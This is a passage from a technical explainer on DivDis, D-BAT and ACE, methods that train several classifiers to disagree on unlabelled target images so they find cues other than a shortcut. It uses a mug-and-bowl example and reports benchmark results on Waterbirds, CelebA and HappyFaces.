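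Here $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum P \ln (P/Q)$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $P$ describes how often the two heads give each pair of labels (mug and mug, mug and bowl, and so on), and $Q$ describes how often each pair would occur if the heads' labels were unrelated. The result is the mutual information between the heads' labels. It is zero when knowing one head's label for a target image is no help in guessing the other's. (The disagreement part of an ensemble's uncertainty is also a mutual information, but it describes a single image, whereas this one describes a whole batch.)

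Lee and colleagues decided against training the heads to give opposite labels, which might seem simpler, because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every image yet use the same cue. For example, a head that labels every bright target picture a bowl has learned nothing about shape. The mutual information penalty is as high for this pair as for two identical heads, because in both cases one head's label determines the other's.

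Independence has a loophole of its own. A head that gives every target image the same label is independent of any other head, because its label never varies. The third term closes this loophole:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big).$$

It compares the share of target images that the head assigns to each label with an expected share $p(y)$. If the engineer expects the target data to have about the same mix of labels as the source data, they can use the source proportions as $p(y)$. On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues found that the choice of $p(y)$ made little difference.

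The table gives both target terms for the 1,000 unlabelled photographs when the first head uses brightness and $p(y)$ is half mugs and half bowls. The values assume that every label is certain.

| Second head's rule on the target images | Agreement with the first head | $L_{\text{MI}}$ | $L_{\text{reg}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Opposite of brightness | 0% | 0.693 | 0 |
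| "Mug" for everything | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Shape | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Only shape adds nothing to either term of the loss. A head that followed the second or third rule could fit the source labels only if it could distinguish target photographs from source photographs, which is sometimes easy.

Lee and colleagues tracked how the heads separated in a small test with points on a plane. In the source data, one class filled the upper left quarter of a square and the other the lower right, so either a vertical or a horizontal line could separate the classes. The unlabelled points covered all four quarters. For about the first 100 steps, both heads learned nearly the same boundary as standard training, and their mutual information rose. It then fell as one head moved towards the vertical line and the other towards the horizontal. With 20 heads, the boundaries spread over the whole range of straight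 lines that fit the source data. DivDis still found both lines when the team added noise that made the correct line slightly less accurate on the source data.

### D-BAT

D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, starts from a worst-case argument. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, ask how wrong a trained classifier $h_1$ could be on target images whose labels nobody knows. Let $L_T(h, h')$ be the share of target images on which two rules differ, and let $h_T$ be the rule that gives the true target labels. The classifier's unknown error is then $L_T(h_1, h_T)$. Let $H_S$ be the set of rules that fit the source data best. If at least one rule in this set also labels the target images correctly, then

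$$L_T(h_1, h_T) \le \max_{h \in H_S} L_T(h_1, h).$$

This holds because the correct rule is one of the candidates on the right, so the maximum is at least the true error. The right-hand side also contains no target labels.

In the mug example, $h_1$ is the brightness rule, which is wrong on 500 of the 1,000 target photographs. The engineer can't count these mistakes, but can search for a rule that fits the source photographs and differs from the brightness rule on as many target photographs as possible. If brightness and shape are the only cues available, any such rule must agree with the brightness rule on the bright mugs and dim bowls, because they look just like source photographs. It can differ on at most the other 500, as the shape rule does. The worst-case error is therefore 50%, the same as the true error. With more cues, it could be higher.

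Searching for this most different rule amounts to training a second classifier. Pagliardini and colleagues turn the requirement to fit the source data into an ordinary loss and minimise agreement instead of maximising disagreement:

$$\min_{h_2} \; L_S(h_2) + \alpha\, A_T(h_1, h_2).$$

With two labels, 0 and 1, the agreement on a target image $x$ is

$$A_x(h_1, h_2) = -\ln\big(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\big),$$

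where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to label 0, and so on. If each classifier drew its label at random according to its own probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that the two labels differed.

Suppose both classifiers give a photograph a 0.95 probability of being a mug. The chance that their labels differ is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.095 \approx 2.35$. If the second classifier instead gives "bowl" a probability of 0.95, the chance rises to $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$ and the loss falls to 0.10. If it gave each label a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, so confident disagreement produces a lower loss than uncertainty.

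For more than two labels, D-BAT takes the label to which one of the classifiers gives the highest probability and groups all the others into a single second label, so that the two-label formula applies. For example, if the new classifier's top label is "mug", the loss is lower when the earlier classifier gives "mug" a lower probability.

D-BAT trains its classifiers one after another, as separate networks. The first uses standard training and is then frozen. The second learns to fit the source data and disagree with the first, and a third, if there is one, learns to disagree with both. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training two classifiers at once but found it unstable. In their test with points on a plane, it produced two different rules, but both were more complex than necessary, and neither was the simple rule that standard training finds. They want to keep that rule because nobody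 knows beforehand whether the easiest cue is wrong.

The method can be proven to find the second cue in an idealised case. Let $C$ and $S$ be cues with values 0 and 1, such as colour and shape. In the source data both always equal the label, and the first classifier uses only $C$. The unlabelled images show the two combinations missing from the source data, $C=1, S=0$ and $C=0, S=1$, equally often. The first classifier labels these 1 and 0, so the second minimises the agreement loss by labelling them 0 and 1, which matches $S$. Since $S$ also matches the labels in the source data, the second classifier learns to follow $S$ everywhere and ignore $C$. The proof assumes that the unlabelled images show the cues in new combinations and that there is no third cue the second classifier could use instead.

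Pagliardini and colleagues consider mutual information the wrong measure of diversity. If a brightness rule and a shape rule conflict on *every* unlabelled image, their mutual information is at its maximum, so DivDis penalises them as if they were identical. They showed this with points on a plane, where the unlabelled points came only from the two quarters in which the rules conflict. Maximising disagreement picked the correct vertical line, while minimising mutual information picked a diagonal. But in Lee and colleagues' version, the unlabelled points covered all four quarters, the rules conflicted on half of them, and minimising mutual information picked the correct line. Which loss works better therefore depends on the mix rate.

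### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues removed 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds so that the shortcut always matched the label. They did the same for four pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The unlabelled images came from the original validation sets, where the shortcut and the label do not always match. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50%.

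| Dataset: label / shortcut | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird / background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth / lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive / smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up / big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

(JTT scored 26.5% on Waterbirds. The paper prints two conflicting sets of CelebA figures for it.)

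The DivDis figures are for the better head, which Lee and colleagues chose using 16 labelled target images. Standard training and Group DRO had neither these labels nor the unlabelled images, so the gaps in the table are larger than the advantage of the method itself. Two other comparisons are fairer. The ordinary ensemble, at 34.8% on Waterbirds, hardly improved when the team used target labels to pick the better member. They also gave standard training and last-layer retraining up to 128 labelled target images, but DivDis did better with four than either did with 128. Labels therefore can't account for most of the gain on Waterbirds.

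DivDis did worse than standard training when the label was wavy hair, an exception that Lee and colleagues don't explain. Standard training already reached 71.9% on this label, which suggests that hair was about as easy to learn as cheekbones. Making the heads independent could do more harm than good when the ordinary classifier uses the intended cue well.

The term that stops a head from predicting the same label for every image helped on some tasks more than others. Removing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 73.5% to 67.4% on the make-up task, but made almost no difference on the open-mouth and attractiveness tasks. DivDis also worked on a text task in which negation words such as "never" were a shortcut to the label. Its worst-group accuracy there was 71.5%, compared with 22.8% for standard training and 33.3% for guessing.

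MNIST-CIFAR pairs images of digits with photographs of vehicles. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on target images whose label depended on the vehicle, while standard training, Group DRO and JTT stayed at chance. Heat maps showed that one DivDis head used the digit and the other used the photograph.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the same kind of picture, on digits joined to pictures of clothing, and on coloured digits. In each source set the shortcut predicted the label perfectly, and in the target images it was random. These are overall accuracies in per cent:

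| Shortcut | Intended cue | Guessing | Standard training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape of the digit | 10 | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digit | Coat or dress | 50 | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Digit | Car or truck | 50 | 50.0 | 73.3 |

These results used unlabelled images from the target distribution. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles, accuracy on cars and trucks was only 58.0%. D-BAT's figures, like those of DivDis, are for the better of two classifiers. The researchers chose it by its accuracy on labelled validation images in which the shortcut was random, so they used labelled exceptions to the shortcut for selection, though not for training.

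Both methods were about 20 percentage points less accurate at telling cars from trucks than Shah and colleagues' GoogLeNet, which reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. Part of that gap may come from the network, since D-BAT used LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. But the second classifier also has a harder task than one trained on photographs alone. It can fit every source image using the digit, so it has to learn to distinguish the vehicles from the unlabelled images alone.

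### Results on ordinary benchmarks

When the source data contain exceptions, DivDis has to compete with methods that give them extra weight. Lee and colleagues used the original Waterbirds, and CelebA with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. They tuned DivDis in two ways, choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels, or the settings with the best average accuracy, which doesn't. The figures for JTT come from its own paper. All are worst-group accuracies on the test images, in per cent:

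| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

DivDis performs almost as well without group labels for tuning as with them, and without them it beats JTT on both datasets. With group labels, it roughly matches JTT on Waterbirds but scores 26 points lower on CelebA. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for standard training on CelebA, about eight points below DivDis. It also lists 88.9% for Group DRO and 88.3% for last-layer retraining, and both methods exceed 91% on Waterbirds. Labelled exceptions are therefore worth using when they are available. DivDis gives the few blond men in CelebA no more weight than any other source image, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement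 on unlabelled faces doesn't make up for this.

D-BAT raised accuracy on the original Waterbirds from 86.0% to 88.7%. These averages are over a test set in which half the birds have a mismatched background, so they aren't comparable with the figures above. Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, was not designed to contain a shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. A single classifier scored 51.1% with D-BAT and 50.4% with standard training, a difference within the variation between runs. Averaging two classifiers gave 52.7% with D-BAT and 52.0% without. D-BAT seems to help much less when no single shortcut dominates.

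Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a shortcut that occurs naturally in real data. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. Such a classifier is useless for patients who haven't been treated yet. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for collapsed lungs without a drain and left it almost unchanged for those with one (0.904 to 0.902). The improvement is small, and the team had chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do this only if it already knew about the shortcut and had recorded which X-rays showed drains.

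### Cost, tuning and the number of classifiers

A DivDis training step takes about twice as much time and memory as a standard one, because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Extra heads add little, since each is only one more layer. D-BAT trains a whole network for each classifier, so the computation it needs grows with the number of classifiers. Training and tuning it on Waterbirds, Office-Home and a set of tumour images took about two weeks on one graphics processor.

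D-BAT trains separate networks, which can learn entirely different features. Pagliardini and colleagues criticise methods that put several classifiers on top of a fixed feature extractor, because simplicity bias may already have removed the harder cue from the features. DivDis shares one extractor between its classifiers but keeps training it, and the mutual information term can push it to represent a second cue. DivDis's good results on Waterbirds show that this can work.

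D-BAT's loss is also easier to compute in small batches. It is a sum over single images, while estimating mutual information takes enough images to measure how often each pair of labels occurs. DivDis estimates this by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each image and averaging the products over the batch. With one image in the batch, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so DivDis's loss is zero whatever the heads predict. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that the estimate requires all or most of the data, but Lee and colleagues obtained their results with ordinary batches.

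Both methods are sensitive to the weight of the disagreement term. Lee and colleagues tried 25 combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the original Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 85.6%. Combinations with low worst-group accuracy also had lower accuracy on held-out source images, so an engineer can use source accuracy to avoid them. The combination with the highest source accuracy, 89.2%, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.7%, close to the best. Choosing by source accuracy also picked the best of nine combinations on CelebA, although its worst-group accuracy was only 53.7%.

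These grids come from data with a partial correlation, where relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy on the source data somewhat. Under complete correlation it doesn't, so source accuracy can be used to detect a disagreement term that is too strong but not one that is too weak. Even the best source accuracy on Waterbirds was well below the 97.3% that *Let Samples Speak* lists for standard training. The two papers may have used different settings, but the difference suggests that training for disagreement reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

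Pagliardini and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 0.000001, depending on the experiment, and chose 0.0001 for Waterbirds. With that value, a target image on which both classifiers give the same label with 0.95 probability adds only 0.000235 to the total loss. The disagreement term can therefore have much influence only after the second classifier fits the source images almost perfectly. They chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on labelled validation images, which for Waterbirds had the same distribution as the target data. Someone without such labels would have to choose $\alpha$ another way.

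More heads help when there are more cues to find. Lee and colleagues tested this with pictures made of four small images, a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the source data. For each cue they recorded the accuracy of whichever head used it best, in per cent:

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
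| Two heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| Four heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

One head can't specialise in two cues, so it makes sense that four heads did better than two. Even with four, no head learned much about the photograph, the hardest cue. An earlier method by Damien Teney and colleagues, which makes classifiers respond to different parts of the input, reached 58.4% on the photograph with 16 separate models. It needed about 15 times as many weights as DivDis with four heads, and it failed on larger versions of the pictures.

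On Waterbirds with complete correlation, which has only two planned cues, Benoit and colleagues found no benefit from more than two classifiers. They measured the worst-group accuracy of the best classifier in each set. For DivDis it was 49.4% with two heads and between 48.4% and 51.7% with three to five. For D-BAT it was 57.1% with any number from two to five, presumably because none of the added classifiers was better than the first two. These runs used the second-best network for each method, to see whether more classifiers could make up for a poorer network. With many more heads, such as 64, DivDis became less accurate. Testing D-BAT with that many would have taken too much computation.

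Adding classifiers can still help if the system averages their predictions instead of picking one. Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT ensembles of up to five networks were more accurate than ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds and Office-Home. The advantage was clearest on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is stronger.

### Disagreement without a meaningful cue

Two classifiers can achieve a low value of either loss without learning a second cue. Suppose every target photograph has a date stamp in the corner and no source photograph does. The second classifier could follow the brightness rule when there is no stamp and reverse it when there is one. It would fit all the source labels and disagree with the brightness rule on all 1,000 target photographs. At 0.95 confidence, its average agreement loss under D-BAT would be 0.10. The shape rule agrees with the brightness rule on half the photographs,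 so its average loss would be $(2.35 + 0.10)/2 \approx 1.23$. D-BAT would therefore favour the stamp rule, and the engineer would have two classifiers that both depend on brightness.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't produce different cues when telling the unlabelled images from the source images is easier than learning a second cue. DivDis prevents one head from reversing the other's labels on the unlabelled images, because exact opposites have the maximum mutual information. But a head could still use brightness on unstamped photographs and label stamped ones as mugs whenever they are in landscape format. If half the pictures of each brightness are in landscape format, this rule is independent of brightness and gives each label equally often. Both target terms are then zero, as they are for shape.

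Pagliardini and colleagues needed a smaller $\alpha$ for their larger networks. They suggest that one reason is that larger networks can more easily memorise how to disagree on particular unlabelled images without changing how they classify the source images. They also preferred small values when the unlabelled images were close to the source data. If the first classifier is already right about most of those images, a second classifier will usually be wrong where it disagrees.

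*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses the same idea without a separate unlabelled collection. It trains spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, on overhead images of the Earth's surface, blurring each image with probability 0.3. One loss term trains all the heads to label the clean images correctly, and a second encourages them to differ on the blurred ones. Blur, like a date stamp, is easy to detect, so the heads may learn to disagree whenever an image is blurred. This could be enough for the paper's purpose of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the heads may not disagree on a sharp photograph of a dim mug.

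Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ target images there can be $2n-1$ rules that are each right on at most half the images, even though any two of them agree on at most half. With four images, for example, one rule can be wrong on all four, and six others can each be right on a different pair. Any two of these seven rules agree on two images or none, so they are very diverse, but none does better than guessing. A sufficiently flexible network could fit the source data perfectly and still label the target images by any of these rules.

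DivDis and D-BAT avoid this outcome in practice because training favours some of these rules over others. Benoit and colleagues found that the second classifier, like the first, tends to learn an easy rule. The simplicity bias that makes a standard classifier rely on brightness can therefore make the second classifier rely on shape, if shape is the next easiest cue. In the landscape example, the losses are equal, so this bias determines the result.

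Which cues are easier to learn depends on the network and its pretraining. Benoit and colleagues found that the best network was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the second best on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home, but no network was best on both datasets. Performance on ImageNet did not reliably predict which networks would do well. ViT-MAE, a vision transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, was the most accurate on ImageNet but did much worse than the best alternatives with both methods. ViT-DINO, which came third on ImageNet, failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

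## Limiting disagreement to the inputs where cues conflict

The losses of DivDis and D-BAT don't depend on how many target images have conflicting cues. Suppose the mug classifier's 1,000 target photographs consist of 450 bright mugs, 450 dim bowls, 50 dim mugs and 50 bright bowls, so that the mix rate is 10%. The brightness rule and the shape rule agree on 900 of them. To detect the other 100, an engineer needs one classifier that follows each rule, so that the two disagree on exactly those 100.

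DivDis penalises that pair, because its disagreement term is the mutual information between the two heads' labels. When both rules label half the images "mug" and the mix rate is $r$, the mutual information is

$$\ln 2 + r \ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

At $r = 0.1$ this is 0.37 nats, more than half the maximum of 0.69. The second head could reduce it to zero by using shape on the 100 conflicting photographs and mislabelling 200 of the bright mugs and 200 of the dim bowls. It would then disagree with the brightness head on half the photographs, as the DivDis objective favours, but 400 of its labels would be wrong. The source data limit this mislabelling, because those 400 photographs look like labelled source photographs that the head also has to fit. Training therefore ends in a compromise between the two terms.

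D-BAT adds a penalty for every target image on which the classifiers agree, so its loss on the correct pair is lowest when the cues conflict in every image. The table gives the correct pair's loss under DivDis, assuming every label is certain, and under D-BAT, assuming 95% confidence.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.79 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
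| 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Benoit and colleagues independently found that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. This matters because world-induced shortcuts, such as the water behind waterbirds, fail only occasionally, so mix rates are often low.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that encourages disagreement on only some of the target images and ignores the rest.

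### Concept extrapolation and HappyFaces

ACE grew out of concept extrapolation, a broader idea in AI safety. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind an AI system's goals break down in a new situation. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts to the new situation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues add in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that the extension has to be safe.

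Sometimes a concept has only one sensible extension to new cases. A car painted a new colour, for example, is still a car. But Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of heat corresponds to at least two modern concepts, the physicist's temperature and the sensation of feeling hot. The labels on the mug photographs are ambiguous in the same way, since "bright thing" and "thing with a handle" are both possible extensions of "mug".

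Usually, far more than two cues predict the label. In Armstrong's example, each training image shows one digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two cues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label. If the unlabelled images show a zero above a one, it is useful to distinguish top from bottom. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, other cues matter. The unlabelled images therefore determine which explanations are worth separating. For this reason, Lee and colleagues compare rules by the labels they assign to the target images.

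In 2022 Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation, turned the problem into a benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without labels for the mismatched pictures.

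The benchmark's two measures favor methods that work at low mix rates. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and the second is average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%. The baseline score is high. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, two copies of a classifier that reads the word would average 75%, because they would be right about every word and half the expressions.

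Aligned AI reported that its method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 out of 1 over the whole range. It found that DivDis worked best at a mix rate around 50%. The company obtained these results on its own benchmark, HappyFaces, which may be easier than most real problems. An engineer could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters by visual similarity, use the labelled pictures to identify the two matching clusters, and conclude that the other two contain the mismatches. Large printed words make such clusters likely, but a bird's habitat or a faint trace of the camera may not.

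### How ACE works

The engineer first chooses a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 0.1, meaning that at least 10% of the target images are thought to be conflicting. ACE then trains two heads on a shared network. They can disagree about a photograph in two ways, either "mug" from the first head and "bowl" from the second or the reverse, so there are two disagreement groups. Training repeats these steps:

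1. For each target image, estimate how likely it is to fall in each group. For the first group this is $p_1(\text{mug})\,p_2(\text{bowl})$, the first head's probability of "mug" times the second head's probability of "bowl".
2. In each group, select the $k$ images with the highest values.
3. Give the selected images opposite labels for the two heads. In the first group, the first head's label is "mug" and the second head's is "bowl".
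4. Train both heads on these labels and on the source labels. A selected image in the first group adds $-\ln p_1(\text{mug}) - \ln p_2(\text{bowl})$ to the loss, while an image that isn't selected adds nothing.

With 1,000 target images and a lower bound of 0.1 split equally between the groups, $k$ is 50 per group. The heads can agree on the other 900 images without penalty, whereas D-BAT would penalize each agreement. ACE starts with zero images per group and raises the number to $k$ in equal steps, one after each pass through the data.

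It may seem odd that this can work, because at the start of training both heads probably use brightness and label a dim mug "bowl". The ranking needs only a small difference between them. Suppose the first head happens to give shape slightly more weight than the second:

| Image | First head: probability of "mug" | Second head: probability of "mug" | First "mug", second "bowl" | First "bowl", second "mug" |
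|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright mug | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Dim bowl | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Dim mug | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Bright bowl | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Dim mugs rank highest in the first group and bright bowls in the second. The first head therefore learns the shape rule, labeling dim mugs "mug" and bright bowls "bowl". The second head learns the opposite labels, which match the brightness rule. Each round of training increases the difference between the heads and makes the rankings clearer.

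Some early selections will be wrong, since a mug in slightly weak light may also get uncertain predictions and rank highly. But training one head to call this mug a bowl should be difficult, because similar photographs in the source data are labeled "mug", while the source data has no photographs that conflict with the new label of a dim mug. This should push ordinary images down the ranking over time, and starting with a small $k$ limits the harm from wrong selections until then. Some risk remains, because training a classifier on its own predictions can also reinforce its mistakes.

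### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues compare the three losses using proper scoring, an idea from statistics. Here, a loss is proper if no pair of classifiers can score lower than the pair that follows the two correct rules. If the loss isn't proper, better optimisation can make the classifiers worse.

For two labels, they prove that DivDis's loss is proper only when the mix rate equals

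$$r^* = a(1-b) + b(1-a),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of target images that the two rules label "mug". If both shares are one half, $r^*$ is 0.5. Uneven labels move it. In the version of CelebA that they used, the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, and $r^*$ rose from 0.40 to 0.96 as they raised the mix rate from 0.10 to 1.00. At a mix rate of 0.75 the two values coincided, so DivDis's loss was proper there even though three quarters of the images were conflicting.

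D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, while ACE's is proper whenever the lower bound for each disagreement group is no higher than that group's true share. If the 1,000 photographs include at least 50 dim mugs and 50 bright bowls, the correct pair ranks those images above all the others, so all 100 selected images have conflicting cues. If the pair also assigns its labels probability 1, its loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

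Now suppose that only 20 photographs in each group have conflicting cues. ACE still selects 50 per group, so it also pushes the pair to disagree on 30 ordinary photographs in each. At 95% confidence, the correct pair has a loss of 0.10 on each photograph with conflicting cues and 3.05 on each selected ordinary one, an average of 1.87 over the selected photographs. A pair that mislabels some ordinary photographs can now have a lower loss.

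The proof assumes that ACE ranks the whole target set at once, but Daniels and colleagues trained on batches of 64 target images. With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects about three images per group from each batch. If exactly 5% of the target images are dim mugs, a random batch contains fewer than three of them about 37% of the time. Even a lower bound that is exactly right can therefore cause some false disagreement, which is a reason to set it slightly below the expected mix rate.

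Setting the lower bound much too low also causes a problem, because classifiers can then reach zero loss while missing many of the conflicts. A proper loss guarantees that no pair of classifiers scores better than the correct pair, but other pairs can tie with it. Daniels and colleagues note that standard training is also proper in this sense. If there are 250 dim mugs and 250 bright bowls, a lower bound of 0.1 requires disagreement on only 50 of each. Two classifiers that disagree on only those 100 inputs have zero loss but miss the other 400 conflicts.

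The engineer also needs some idea of how the conflicting inputs split between the two groups, as well as how many there are. At a mix rate of 0.5, a set of 1,000 target images from Daniels and colleagues' version of CelebA would contain about 490 dark-haired women and 10 blond men. Dividing a lower bound of 0.1 equally would require at least 50 images in each group, far more than the 10 blond men available. Daniels and colleagues therefore applied a single bound to both groups together on the three datasets with uneven groups, and separate bounds on the other three. Each version did significantly better on the kind of data they chose it for.

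### Choosing the lower bound

An engineer may be able to estimate the mix rate from knowledge of the subject. For example, a hospital might know that about a tenth of its patients arrive untreated. When no such estimate is available, Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with several lower bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data containing both labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

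The comparison is possible because ACE averages its disagreement loss over the selected images. As long as the cues conflict in all of them, selecting more shouldn't change the average much. In the example with 20 dim mugs and 20 bright bowls, the correct pair's average is 0.10 at lower bounds of 0.02 and 0.04, then rises to 1.08 at 0.06 and 1.87 at 0.10. The engineer would choose 0.04, the highest lower bound before the increase.

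Trained heads won't match the correct rules as neatly, and the increase is often less obvious. On the four image datasets, validation loss was a very strong indicator of the mix rate for artificially combined pictures and a moderately strong one for Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers used the true mix rates and the test results to choose the cut-off for too large an increase, and they call it somewhat ad hoc. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that an engineer without target labels would have chosen an equally good cut-off. The method also takes many training runs.

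The same validation loss can also help with other choices, such as when to stop training. For ACE, it was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy, while for DivDis and D-BAT the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. Source loss alone was a poor guide for ACE because lower source loss tended to accompany higher test error. Lee and colleagues could tune DivDis by source accuracy when the correlation was partial, but in these tests, where it was complete, source loss was unrelated to DivDis's performance.

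### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets in which the shortcut always matched the label in the source data. One consisted of points on a plane, and two joined handwritten digits to pictures of clothing or vehicles. The others were Waterbirds, CelebA and a text task with negation words as the shortcut. They tried five mix rates in the target data, from 0.10 to 1.00, and compared two versions of ACE, with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, to DivDis and D-BAT. Their main measure combined accuracy on the intended cue and on the shortcut, because a method that finds both explanations should produce an accurate classifier for each.

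ACE outperformed the earlier methods when its lower bound on the mix rate was valid and reasonably close to the true rate. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy at mix rates where their losses were not proper, consistent with the theory. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the text task, ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 had the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate.

That last result is surprising at low mix rates, where a lower bound of 0.5 forces many false disagreements. Raising $k$ gradually explains part of it. Without the gradual increase, the 0.5 version did much worse at low mix rates, while the 0.1 version did only slightly worse. The heads may learn the real conflicts early, before $k$ exceeds the number of real conflicts. On most datasets, the team also kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss, not necessarily the final one. If this explanation is right,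 an excessive lower bound is less harmful in practice than in theory. However, the averages come from only three training runs per setting.

### Results on ordinary Waterbirds

The team also tested ACE on the original Waterbirds dataset to see whether it still works when the source data contain exceptions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and, for the worst group, the spread between runs.

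| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group (bird) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the spread between DivDis's own runs, so the two results are better described as comparable. Daniels and colleagues describe them that way in one place but call the difference substantial in another. ACE has a clear lead in background accuracy, of almost 18 points.

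Classifying birds doesn't require an accurate background head, but warning about conflicting inputs requires both heads to be accurate. The system decides correctly whether to warn if both heads are right or both are wrong, because with only two labels, two errors don't change whether the heads agree. If the heads' errors were independent, the figures in the table would put the share of correct decisions at about 85% of images with ACE and 69% with DivDis. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and the paper doesn't report this measure.

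Proper scoring can't explain ACE's lead here. The default mix rate for Waterbirds is 0.5, the value at which DivDis's loss is proper, so the dataset suits DivDis as well as it suits ACE with a lower bound of 0.5. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 also meets the condition, but its worst-group accuracy was only slightly above that of standard training, so the tightness of the bound mattered more than its validity. ACE's direct labels for selected images may also produce a cleaner background head than a mutual information penalty does, although the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

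Giving the second head the true background labels in training raised DivDis's background accuracy from 72.9% to 92.4%, close to ACE's 94.8%, and D-BAT's accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%. Daniels and colleagues attribute D-BAT's gain to the first classifier learning the background more cleanly, which gave the second a clearer rule to disagree with. Such labels are rarely available for an unknown shortcut, so these figures mainly show how much less accurate the methods are without them.

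### Why DivDis and D-BAT score lower than in their own papers

In the paper that introduced it, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on ordinary Waterbirds, or 81.0% when Lee and colleagues tuned it by average validation accuracy. It scored 67.7% in the new comparison. Daniels and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their experimental settings suggest that tuning is the most likely cause.

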